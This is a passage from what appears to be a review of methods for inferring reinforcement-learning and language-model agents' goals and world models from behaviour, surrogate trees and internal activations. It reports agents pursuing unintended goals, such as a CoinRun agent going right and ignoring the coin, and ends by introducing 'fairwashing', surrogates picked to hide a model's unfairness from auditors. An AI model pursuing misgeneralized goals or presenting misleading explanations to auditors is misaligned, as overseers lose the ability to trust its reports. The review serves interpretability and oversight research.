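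Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision $d^*$ when someone fixes the variables $Z$ at the value $z$. Let $c$ be what the agent sees before deciding, and let $Y$ be the outcome it maximizes, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each decision $d$, the observations supply three numbers. The first, $q_d = P_d(c,z)$, is how often $c$ and $z$ occur together, and $m_d$ is the average of $Y$ in those cases. The last, $u_d = 1-P_d(z)$, is how often $Z$ has some other value. The observer can rule out $d^*$ exactly when there is another decision $d$ for which

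$$\frac{m_d\,q_d}{q_d+u_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}$$

The left side is the worst that $d$ could do and the right side is the best that $d^*$ could do, given everything observed. If the inequality holds for some $d$, a grounded agent will not choose $d^*$, whichever internal model it has. If it holds for no $d$, some internal model that fits the observations makes $d^*$ at least as good as the alternatives.

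In the medical example the agent sees nothing before deciding, so both denominators equal 1. Treatment B worked for 40 percent of all patients who also had high blood pressure, so 0.4 is its worst case with the second drug. Treatment A worked for 20 percent, and adding the 60 percent whose response is unknown gives a best case of 0.8. B's advantage over A could therefore be as low as $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$. By the same calculation, A's advantage over B could be as low as $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

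The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was already common in the recordings. If 90 percent of patients had high blood pressure, and B worked for all of them while A worked for a third, B's worst case would be 0.9 and A's best case 0.4, so the AI would have to prefer B. As the new situation becomes rarer, the worst case approaches 0 and the best case approaches 1, until the observer can no longer rule out either choice. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, no observations can rule out any decision. Watching the agent in several environments where it is grounded can narrow the range.

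All this assumes that the observer knows what the agent maximizes. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned its own notion of health. If that notion counts at least 90 percent of the observed good outcomes as good, the two bounds weaken to −0.64 and −0.82. Without any assumption about how the AI's notion relates to the observed outcomes, both bounds are −1. An observer who is unsure of the agent's goal therefore needs such an assumption to predict its decisions in a new environment.

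### Recovering a world model from choices

The theorem most favorable to behavioral evidence concerns agents that can pursue many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that receive a goal as input, such as "reach this state, then that one". The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in the longest such sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed rules, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must see the full state and act without randomness.

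Under these assumptions, a researcher can work out the environment's transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it chooses. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 70 percent of the time. The researcher gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can step left and then have the door open on at most $k$ of the next 20 pushes, or step right and then have the door open on more than $k$. The agent can't affect how often the door opens, so an optimal agent chooses the more likely result, stepping right for every $k$ up to 13 and left from 14 on. The switch at 14 shows that the agent's choices reflect a probability of about 14 in 20, or 0.7.

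For a transition with true probability $p$, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate $\hat{p}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth $n = 101$ and about 0.007 at $n = 10{,}001$. Even an agent that fails often must encode an accurate model in its policy if it retains some competence at very long goals.

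They tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. By contrast, they prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act randomly if $\delta$ is below one half. Above that limit, it could choose between the two options by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing. The agent also need not see the full state. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to it, because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first step, the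 agent can therefore move at random until it has pushed the door often enough, and it may succeed without knowing it. Its only real decision is the first one, where it has to compare two probabilities. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes.

This also weakens any argument that the theorem shows an agent is planning. An agent that moves at random after its first step isn't comparing future action sequences, yet a researcher can recover the transition probabilities from its choices. The theorem is also of little use for most of the agents that researchers have distilled into trees. A Pong network, for example, has one task and no input for goals, so researchers can't give it the goals that the method requires.

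Richens and colleagues point out that planning, inverse reinforcement learning and their own method each use two of the same three things (a goal, a model of the environment and a policy) to derive the third. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their method derives a model from a policy and a goal. An observer who has only the policy must therefore assume a model to use inverse reinforcement learning, or a goal to use their method.

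### Information in a policy and variables in a network

Richens and colleagues show that a competent policy contains information about its environment, but the network may not store that information in a variable. A lookup table could list "right" for each $k$ up to 13 and "left" from 14 on. Their method would recover 0.7 from this table, although no entry contains that number. If a network instead stored the probability in one activation and used it to choose, changing that activation to 0.4 would move the switch from 14 to 8 and shift its choices for related goals too. The theorem applies to both the table and the network, so telling them apart requires an internal intervention, as with the two programs on the ring.

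They acknowledge that their result doesn't show how an agent uses its world model, or whether it plans with it. They see an advantage in working from the policy alone, because the method needs no access to the weights and avoids the risk that a probe supplies the world model itself. But their method can miss a world model that a probe would find, because a network may represent its environment accurately and then plan so badly that its choices don't reveal this.

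All of these methods give the same answers for an exact surrogate as for the network, such as which rewards fit and which treatments are left open. The surrogate can't provide more evidence about the reward than the policy does, because researchers compute it from the policy. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that anything computed from a source of data is at least as ambiguous as the source. If two rewards lead to the same policy, distilling that policy into a tree can't show which of them the agent has.

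### Surrogates that match only on visited states

Most surrogates match their networks only in states like those in the recordings, so more rewards fit their behaviour. Suppose every recording of the robot begins in room 2, and the robot always goes on to room 3. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines a reward as fitting such partial evidence if it makes the recorded actions optimal in the recorded states. The original reward fits, and so does one that also gives 0.11 for each step of waiting in room 1. Waiting there forever would be worth 1.1, or 0.99 from room 2 after discounting, which is just less than the 1 for entering room 3. But a robot that started in room 1 would leave under the original reward and stay forever under the other. A tree fitted to the recordings can't show which of the two rewards the robot has.

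Some randomness in the agent's behavior helps, because the robot would then sometimes enter room 1. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for agents that randomize in a known way in a fixed environment, the only remaining ambiguities are potential shaping and changes to rewards in situations the agent never reaches.

Using a surrogate in place of the network is riskier when a method depends on new environments or unusual goals. In Amin and Singh's experiments, a tree fitted in one maze might repeat its old moves where the network would respond to a new wall, so the inferred reward would describe the tree rather than the network. The method of Richens and colleagues depends on goals such as opening a door on more than 13 of 20 pushes, which are unlikely to appear in any recording of the agent's behaviour. Any transition probabilities recovered from a surrogate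 would therefore depend on how it extrapolates. Bellot and colleagues also need to know the outcome of every available decision, including those the agent normally avoids. A table of the agent's usual actions doesn't contain those outcomes, however closely it matches the network.

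## Looking for an agent's goal in its behaviour and in its network

An agent that does badly in a new environment may still be competently pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this failure goal misgeneralization. They trained several agents that fail in this way, and other researchers later examined one agent's network, so its behavior and its activations can be compared as evidence of what it was pursuing.

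### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. It acted as if its goal were to move right, which had earned the full reward throughout training.

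Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5 percent for a crude policy that picked at random between three rightward moves. That policy got so many coins because the coin is often in the way. They think the trained agent did better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

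A random policy is a weak comparison because it also dies or gets stuck more often. Langosco and colleagues instead estimated how often a policy that could not see the coin would touch it by accident. Their agent missed the coin less often than such a policy would, so the coin may have influenced its moves somewhat.

Placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find them elsewhere.

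When the coin is always at the end, the reward is ambiguous because "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit the training rewards equally well. For such cases, Armstrong and colleagues built a method that compared training images with unlabeled images from 50 new levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for each goal. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.4 percent of levels. When a person chose the coin reward and the agent trained further on it, the figure rose to 71.7 percent.

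### What the value estimates suggested

The CoinRun network has two outputs. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, so the states with high estimates may indicate the agent's goal, but this inference could be wrong.

Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the final wall. They then changed the wall so that the agent could walk through it. An agent that sought the wall would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, even though the critic's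 estimate was typically highest just before the wall.

The critic was therefore a misleading guide to what the actor would do. The two can differ because the actor doesn't use the critic when it chooses a move. The ordinary test levels could not have revealed the mismatch, because moving right and going to the wall look the same until the agent can get past the wall.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure the difference between lost skill and a different goal. They used Orseau and colleagues' method to estimate the probability that a path came from an "agent" rather than a "device" with fixed reactions. In a 20-by-20 grid, they generated paths that went directly to the goal's former location and paths that wandered randomly until they reached a memorized route. The method gave the direct paths a 99.99 percent probability of coming from an agent, and the wandering paths 6.7 percent.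 They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide which goals to consider.

### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network from a version of this experiment in which the cheese could be anywhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. The network has 3.5 million weights and no memory, and it uses a picture of the whole maze to choose each move of a mouse.

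In training, the cheese was usually a few squares from the corner, so going to the corner would not have been enough to earn the reward. The network must have learned to use the cheese's position, at least within that region. In new mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes went toward the corner, and in a few mazes did neither.

Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept those with a decision square, a fork where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. They also discarded mazes with cheese in the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the remaining 5,239 mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

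They used logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Ten of their 11 variables were distances between the fork, the cheese and the corner, measured in a straight line or in steps along the maze. Six of the variables predicted better than the 71.4 percent baseline on their own. All six had negative coefficients, meaning that the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when these distances were greater.

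A regression on all six predictors was right 84.1 percent of the time, but many of the predictors measure nearly the same thing. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps between them. When predictors overlap this much, a regression can give one too large a coefficient and offset it with another, so even the sign of a coefficient may be meaningless. The number of steps from the cheese to the corner had a negative coefficient when used alone but a positive one in the joint regression.

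To check for this problem, Mini and colleagues repeated the joint regression on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only three variables always kept the same sign, and those three alone gave 82.4 percent accuracy.

| Distance | Accuracy using only this distance (%) | Accuracy of the other two without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3 | 75.9 |
| Fork to cheese, in steps | 75.4 | 81.9 |
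| Fork to cheese, straight line | 76.1 | 81.7 |

The cheese's distance from the corner is the most useful of the three distances for predicting whether the mouse turns toward the cheese. Dropping either the number of steps or the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese makes the predictions only slightly worse, as expected when one can stand in for the other. Peli Grietzer's follow-up analysis used hand-edited mazes to separate the two. Adding steps to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances reliably made the mouse less likely to turn toward it, so the number of steps does seem to matter. The evidence for the straight-line distance from the fork is weak, because in a second batch of 10,000 runs the regression predicted just as well without it.

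The team's original forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, had reported that a fourth variable also mattered, with the mouse more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was farther from the corner. A commenter warned about correlated predictors, and the follow-up dismissed the effect as a statistical artifact. On its own, that distance predicted the mouse's choice slightly worse than always guessing "cheese".

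The weakly supported variable matters to an account of the mouse's goal because only the number of steps would count if the mouse gave the cheese and the corner fixed values and discounted them by the time needed to reach them. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, each more active in some situations than others. But a single goal might still fit. The follow-up describes a mouse that gains value on every turn from being near the corner, gains a constant amount for sharing a square with the cheese, discounts the future, and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. Grietzer doubts that this model would hold up in detail but had not tested it.

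### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze, which makes 32,768 activations in total. When they moved the cheese, they found 11 channels whose high activations moved with it.

They tested these channels with activation patching, replacing each channel's activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Over 200 mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to carry mainly the cheese's position, along with something else that affects the mouse's moves.

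A broader measure showed less contrast. Across every square in 30 mazes, action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26 percentage points when the cheese's position differed and 0.88 points when it did not. For 11 channels chosen at random, the average changes were 0.54 and 0.60 points. Mini and colleagues would expect a stronger result if their account were entirely accurate, though an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

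Setting a single activation in channel 55 to a high value often made the mouse go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked best for targets near the usual route to the top-right corner. In the comments on the forum post, one of the researchers guessed that changing about 11 activations would steer the mouse to the top left of a large maze half the time and to the bottom right 14 percent of the time.

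To measure the control more carefully, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to a target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they changed one activation and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without deviating only about 3 percent of the time, although it might still reach the target by a detour. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either intervention, so the network must also use the cheese's position in ways the researchers had not found.

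The regression and the channels provide different information about the mouse. The regression, a kind of surrogate, identified conditions under which the mouse tends to reach the cheese. Nobody could have worked out from the 11 channels that the cheese's distance from the corner matters so much. But the regression made the wrong prediction in 17.6 percent of mazes, and it could not have shown that changing one activation would send the mouse somewhere else. It also counted every failure to reach the cheese as the same outcome, whether the mouse went to the corner or got stuck on the way.

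Neither method explained what determines whether the mouse goes toward the cheese or the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, partly explains this. Some components favor the move toward the cheese in some situations and the move toward the corner in others, and the mouse makes the move with more total support.

### Whether a channel contains a goal

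A commenter on the forum post objected that channel 55 may encode only where the cheese is, in which case changing it would give the mouse a false belief about the cheese without changing its goal. One of the researchers replied that any motivation must eventually consist of simple operations, and that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the network draws the mouse to a target that normally matches the cheese. They added in support that different channels seem to encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions.

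The commenter's reading fits the evidence about the channel better. Suppose another mouse had learned to avoid cheese. Its network would also need to represent where the cheese was, and a high activation at an empty square would drive the mouse away from that square. The two mice could have identical versions of channel 55 and differ only in how later layers used it.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted it from the activations throughout an episode, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese, and in many but not all mazes it behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. Adding the vector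 instead of subtracting it did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. This would be expected if the vector represents cheese at a certain place, since the network's input already showed the cheese there.

To change the goal itself, an intervention would have to change how strongly the mouse pursues the encoded position without changing that position. Mini and colleagues came closest with a vector that made the mouse more likely to head for the top-right corner. They suggest that it raises the priority of going there. However, they computed the vector by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could get farther into the corner, so it might only carry information about the layout. Subtracting the vector also did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner.

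For now, the best evidence that the mouse seeks cheese combines both kinds of observation. The channels show that the network has a variable for the cheese's position and uses it, and the movements show that the mouse uses this variable to approach the cheese rather than avoid it.

### A language model and a useless key

The agents above learned their goals from reward in a single game. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that receives its goal in words. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, a text version of a grid and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

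The model made fewer optimal moves as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions. When it needed a key to open a locked door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. They conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games and this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt.

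About 97 percent of moves in this test were optimal, so non-optimal moves toward the key made up only about 2 percent of all moves. There is no figure for how often a mistaken move would approach the key's square by chance. In another test, the model could choose between two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if it had no preference between the routes.

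The prompt could also explain some of this behavior. In all the key tests, it described how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent needs the key before it can open a door. The model may have given these instructions too much weight. Repeating the test with a prompt that doesn't mention keys would help separate this explanation from an association learned in training.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar attraction in an agent whose training explains it better. The agent earned rewards only by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

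### What the probes recovered

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it chooses a move. Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations just before and just after this reasoning and trained probes to reconstruct the grid from them. Given the activations and the coordinates of a square, a probe predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

A small neural network used as a probe was right for about 70 percent of squares, and for 75.7 percent on grids 11 squares wide. A linear probe was right for only 39.1 percent on those grids. The decoded maps were blurred. The neural network usually recognized the squares containing the agent and the goal, but also gave the same labels to nearby squares. Even on the largest grids, its best guess for either position was less than two steps off on average. The neural network was much worse at finding walls.

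These maps may help explain the model's mistakes. Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on each decoded map and found that, on average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map. A purely behavioral test would count these moves as evidence that the model wasn't pursuing the goal, although it may have been pursuing the goal using an inaccurate map.

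The comparison is less convincing because the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded maps did. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87 percent of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 percent on the maps. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced each blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But having more candidates probably also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

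Other probes predicted the next ten moves at once. The best of them got the next move right 41.5 percent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. For longer sequences, however, the probe did better before the reasoning, when it got the next five moves all correct 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1 percent of the time, but that is easy to beat because many routes contain several identical moves in a row.

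The map also became harder to decode after the reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 percent. The model seems to shift from representing the grid broadly, with a rough route, to representing the single move it is about to make. The moves alone could not have revealed this shift. The suggestion that many mistakes come from an imprecise map also depended on the probes, although the findings about the key did not. Arghal and colleagues probed the model only on the plain navigation task, so it is unknown whether the model represents the useless key as something to reach.

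It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes decoded. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in a grid, then copied activations from a run on one version into a run on the other. Copying them at a single layer changed none of the 456 moves they tested. Copying them at all layers changed the model's moves, but replacing so much at once does not show which activations mattered. In the maze network, by contrast, changing one activation was often enough to redirect the mouse.

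### Whether goals can be measured objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that neither behavior nor internals can provide an objective measure of an agent's goals. Their main argument against behavioral measures is that goals can be described at any level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They add that such measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it, although researchers can partly correct for this by testing an agent's abilities separately. With several agents, the calculations become intractable because each agent's best move depends on what it expects the others to do.

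One objection to internal measures is that different networks can implement the same goal in different ways, so a probe trained on some networks may fail on others. Another is that a goal may depend on facts outside the agent. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese even if it is only aware of looking for something yellow. A third is that an agent may not represent its goal at all. The evidence cited for this is a study of mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task.

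In their own experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and used a probe to try to identify each classifier's task from its raw weights. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, though they acknowledge that the result might be due to the type of probe. The experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion, because a classifier's weights determine all its answers. Running it on a few examples from each task would reveal which one it had learned, so the weights contained the information that the probe failed to extract. The studies of the maze and Sokoban networks avoided this difficulty because they looked at activations within one network at a time.

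The best reply to the broader argument is to concede that a measurement of goals depends on which goals the observer considers. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), measures like MacDermott and colleagues' make the interpretation explicit and relative to a set of candidate goals. As with Dennett's stances, the observer chooses the candidates, but how well each one predicts the agent is a matter of fact.

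Experiments can also settle many questions about the details of an agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, so it could have been seeking either the color or the shape. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of test to agents trained to pursue one colored shape and then another. Finer questions always remain, such as whether the agent would also pursue a slightly different yellow, but they matter only if someone needs to predict what it will do in those cases.

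Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. Their criticism still applies when the list of candidate goals leaves out the right one. The researchers who studied the maze network at first expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and they admit in the forum post that they initially dismissed as exceptions the mazes where the mouse did something else.

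## When surrogate evidence should count toward a claim about goals

Action agreement directly tests only what an agent does in familiar states, so each of the five kinds of claim that researchers make about a network needs its own test:

1. *What the agent does in familiar states.* The surrogate has to match the network in episodes that nobody used to fit it, and also in the states the surrogate reaches when it is in control. Researchers should report agreement separately for states where one wrong action is costly.
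2. *Which inputs its action depends on.* Someone has to change one input while holding the correlated ones fixed. The network's action then has to change as the surrogate predicts, and more often than after a random change of the same size. Agreement can't replace this test. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but differ in the features they rely on.
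3. *What it will do in new states.* Researchers have to record the surrogate's predictions before they run the network, and the states have to be of the kind the claim covers. Success with faster falls is little evidence about a moved landing pad.
4. *How it computes the action.* No amount of agreement is enough. A surrogate can suggest a variable to look for, but the claim needs an internal intervention on the network.
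5. *What it is pursuing.* Evidence counts only so far as rival goals predict different results, and the results have to come from the network.

### Two goals and ten levels

Suppose an agent trained in levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, and someone considers "get the coin" and "go right" equally likely as its goal. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a result $D$:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid D)}{P(\text{coin} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{right})}{P(D \mid \text{coin})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{coin})}$$

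The first factor after the equals sign compares how well the two goals predict the result. In the training levels they predict the same actions, so this factor is 1 and the odds stay even. Fitting a tree that agrees with the network in 99 percent of those states doesn't change the odds, even if the tree tests the distance to the coin first. A network that seeks the coin would have produced the same recordings as one that goes right.

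Now the researcher moves the coin in ten levels. Suppose a coin-seeker would pass it by 10 percent of the time, through clumsiness, and a right-goer would pass it 90 percent of the time, picking it up only when it is in the way. Each pass multiplies the odds for "go right" by 9, and each pickup divides them by 9. If the agent passes the coin eight times and picks it up twice, the first factor is

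$$\frac{0.9^8 \times 0.1^2}{0.1^8 \times 0.9^2} = 9^{8-2} = 531{,}441$$

so the odds are 531,441 to 1 in favor of "go right", if the trials are independent. Someone who had started out thinking the coin a thousand times more likely would still end up at about 531 to 1 for going right.

Most of that confidence comes from the two assumed rates, which depend on the agent's ability as well as its goal. Suppose moving the coin confuses the agent so much that even a coin-seeker would pass it 70 percent of the time. The same eight passes and two pickups then give odds of about 0.83 to 1, which slightly favors coin-seeking. Researchers therefore have to estimate both rates. For the coin-seeker, they could train other agents with the coin in random places and count how often those miss it, although these agents would have had practice that the original lacked. For the right-goer, they could estimate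 how often a policy that can't see the coin would touch it by accident, as the CoinRun researchers did.

Ten nearly identical levels, each with the coin on the same high ledge, are closer to one trial than to ten, and a single trial can't multiply the odds by more than 9. The calculation also compares only the goals it is given. "Reach the final wall" predicts the same passes and pickups as "go right", so the odds between them stay even until a researcher tests a case where they predict different behavior, for example by letting the agent walk through the wall.

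### Testing the tree instead of the network

Running the ten levels on the tree would probably be quicker, but the result would describe only the tree. Suppose the network goes right, and the fitting procedure happened to use the distance to the coin, which in training was nearly equal to the distance to the wall. The tree might then collect the coin in nine out of ten levels where the coin has been moved. The same formula would give odds of $9^8$, or about 43 million to 1, in favor of a goal the network doesn't have.

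A surrogate's results can count toward a claim about goals once researchers have shown that it agrees with the network in levels of the same kind. If the tree and the network had made the same choice in 200 levels with moved coins, researchers could reasonably use the tree in place of the network in many more such levels. By then they would already have tested the network, so the tree would mainly save them computing time.

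### Running the tree in place of the network

This problem doesn't arise for someone who discards the network and runs the tree, because any proof about the tree then applies to the system in use. For example, Bastani and colleagues verified a 31-node tree that played a toy version of Pong. At first the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle oscillated. They found they could fix this either by lengthening the paddle or by adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the states where it went wrong. A solver took under five seconds to prove that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, but they had no way of knowing whether it had others.

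A tree can do well in ordinary play and still fail such a check. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, examined trees that they had trained directly on reward to balance a pole on a cart. Their method works like this:

1. Start with the whole range of possible starting states.
2. Cut it along the tree's thresholds into pieces, so that the tree chooses a single action in each piece.
3. Calculate where each piece could be after one step.
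4. Stop if any piece includes a fallen pole or a cart outside the allowed area. Otherwise go back to step 2, for up to 200 steps.

None of the trees with nearly the maximum return passed, and one was provably safe for only 27 steps. The calculation overestimates where the pole could go, so passing proves that a tree is safe, but a tree that fails may still be safe. König and colleagues then trained the trees further, starting many of the episodes in states that led to the violations. This raised the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same approach was more successful on a version of Mountain Car, where in 53 of 60 runs it turned a tree that had failed the check into one that provably reaches the top from every starting position.

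Such a proof covers only the specified property. A tree distilled from an agent that goes right would also go right, and a proof that the tree never touches a monster would not show whether it collects coins.

The case for safety is weaker if only the tree passes verification and the network stays in use. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* takes this approach with groups of drones. Its trees agreed with the networks in 97.9 percent of states and met 16 of 18 requirements. To test whether the results carried over, the researchers simulated the original networks. For seven drones, the collision probability was 0.41 percent when calculated from the trees and 0.38 percent in the simulations. This is good evidence about average behavior from the sampled starting positions, but it doesn't rule out a rare position from which the drones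 would collide under the networks but not under the trees. Researchers who want to keep a network can also try to verify it directly, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) covers methods for doing so after training.

### Using a surrogate to choose tests

A surrogate can also suggest where to look for problems in the network, even if it isn't very accurate. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extract rules from a network and extend them using known symmetries. One rule from a Pac-Man agent is to go north if there is a pellet to the north, a certain ghost is to the west, and no wall blocks the way north or west. Flipped top to bottom, it becomes a rule about going south. The researchers let the network play but overrode its choice wherever the flipped rule applied. This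 raised the reward in six Pac-Man and five driving environments, which exposed weaknesses in the networks.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues adapted this method for ORCAID, where the actions are continuous quantities such as torques. A surrogate that divided the states into just two regions was often enough to expose a weakness. In one such surrogate for the swimming task, the first region covers mostly states where the swimmer is folded up and pushing. They flipped the sign of one joint's angle, which gives the same posture bent the other way, and applied the first region's formula in that mirrored posture. They tested each set of mirrored rules in 500 episodes and compared the returns with those from 1,500 episodes of the unaltered network, using a statistical test that accounts for multiple comparisons.

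A higher return under a mirrored rule doesn't show why the network did worse without it. The network may lack skill in those states, or it may be pursuing something the reward doesn't measure. Rule-based tests can therefore support a claim about behavior in new states, but for a claim about goals, they mostly show where to check an agent's competence.

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate to rank likely failures. The surrogate is a neural network trained on an agent's training records to predict both the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Given a starting situation, such as a road layout, it generates several imagined episodes and estimates the chance of failure. A search guided by these estimates proposes 50 situations, and the researchers then run the real agent on them in a simulator. They tried this on agents that park a car, keep a humanoid robot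 upright and drive using camera images.

| Measure | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the agent's actions that the surrogate predicts ($R^2$) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation between imagined and real episode lengths | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| New failures in 50 tests, DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| New failures in 50 tests, best competing surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

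The correlation for the humanoid is low partly because 93 percent of its episodes run to the time limit, which leaves little variation to predict. Its advantage in failures found was also not statistically significant. An $R^2$ of 0.64 would be a poor basis for explaining how the driving agent chooses its actions, but it is good enough for finding failures because a wrong prediction wastes only one simulation. In some imagined episodes, the car drives past the point where the real one crashes, which lowers the failure scores but can leave their order unchanged.

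A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, since the surrogate may have missed them. One reason to run every test on the finished agent is that the training records came from agents that were still learning. When Xu and colleagues had the final driving agent repeat 5,162 of the recorded situations, 10 percent of the outcomes changed.

### Choosing a surrogate that hides something

Many different surrogates can match a model about equally well, so someone can choose one that leaves out an embarrassing fact. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a company that wants to convince an auditor that its model is fair. Their algorithm searches for short lists of rules that agree with the model but treat two groups of people more equally. It minimizes

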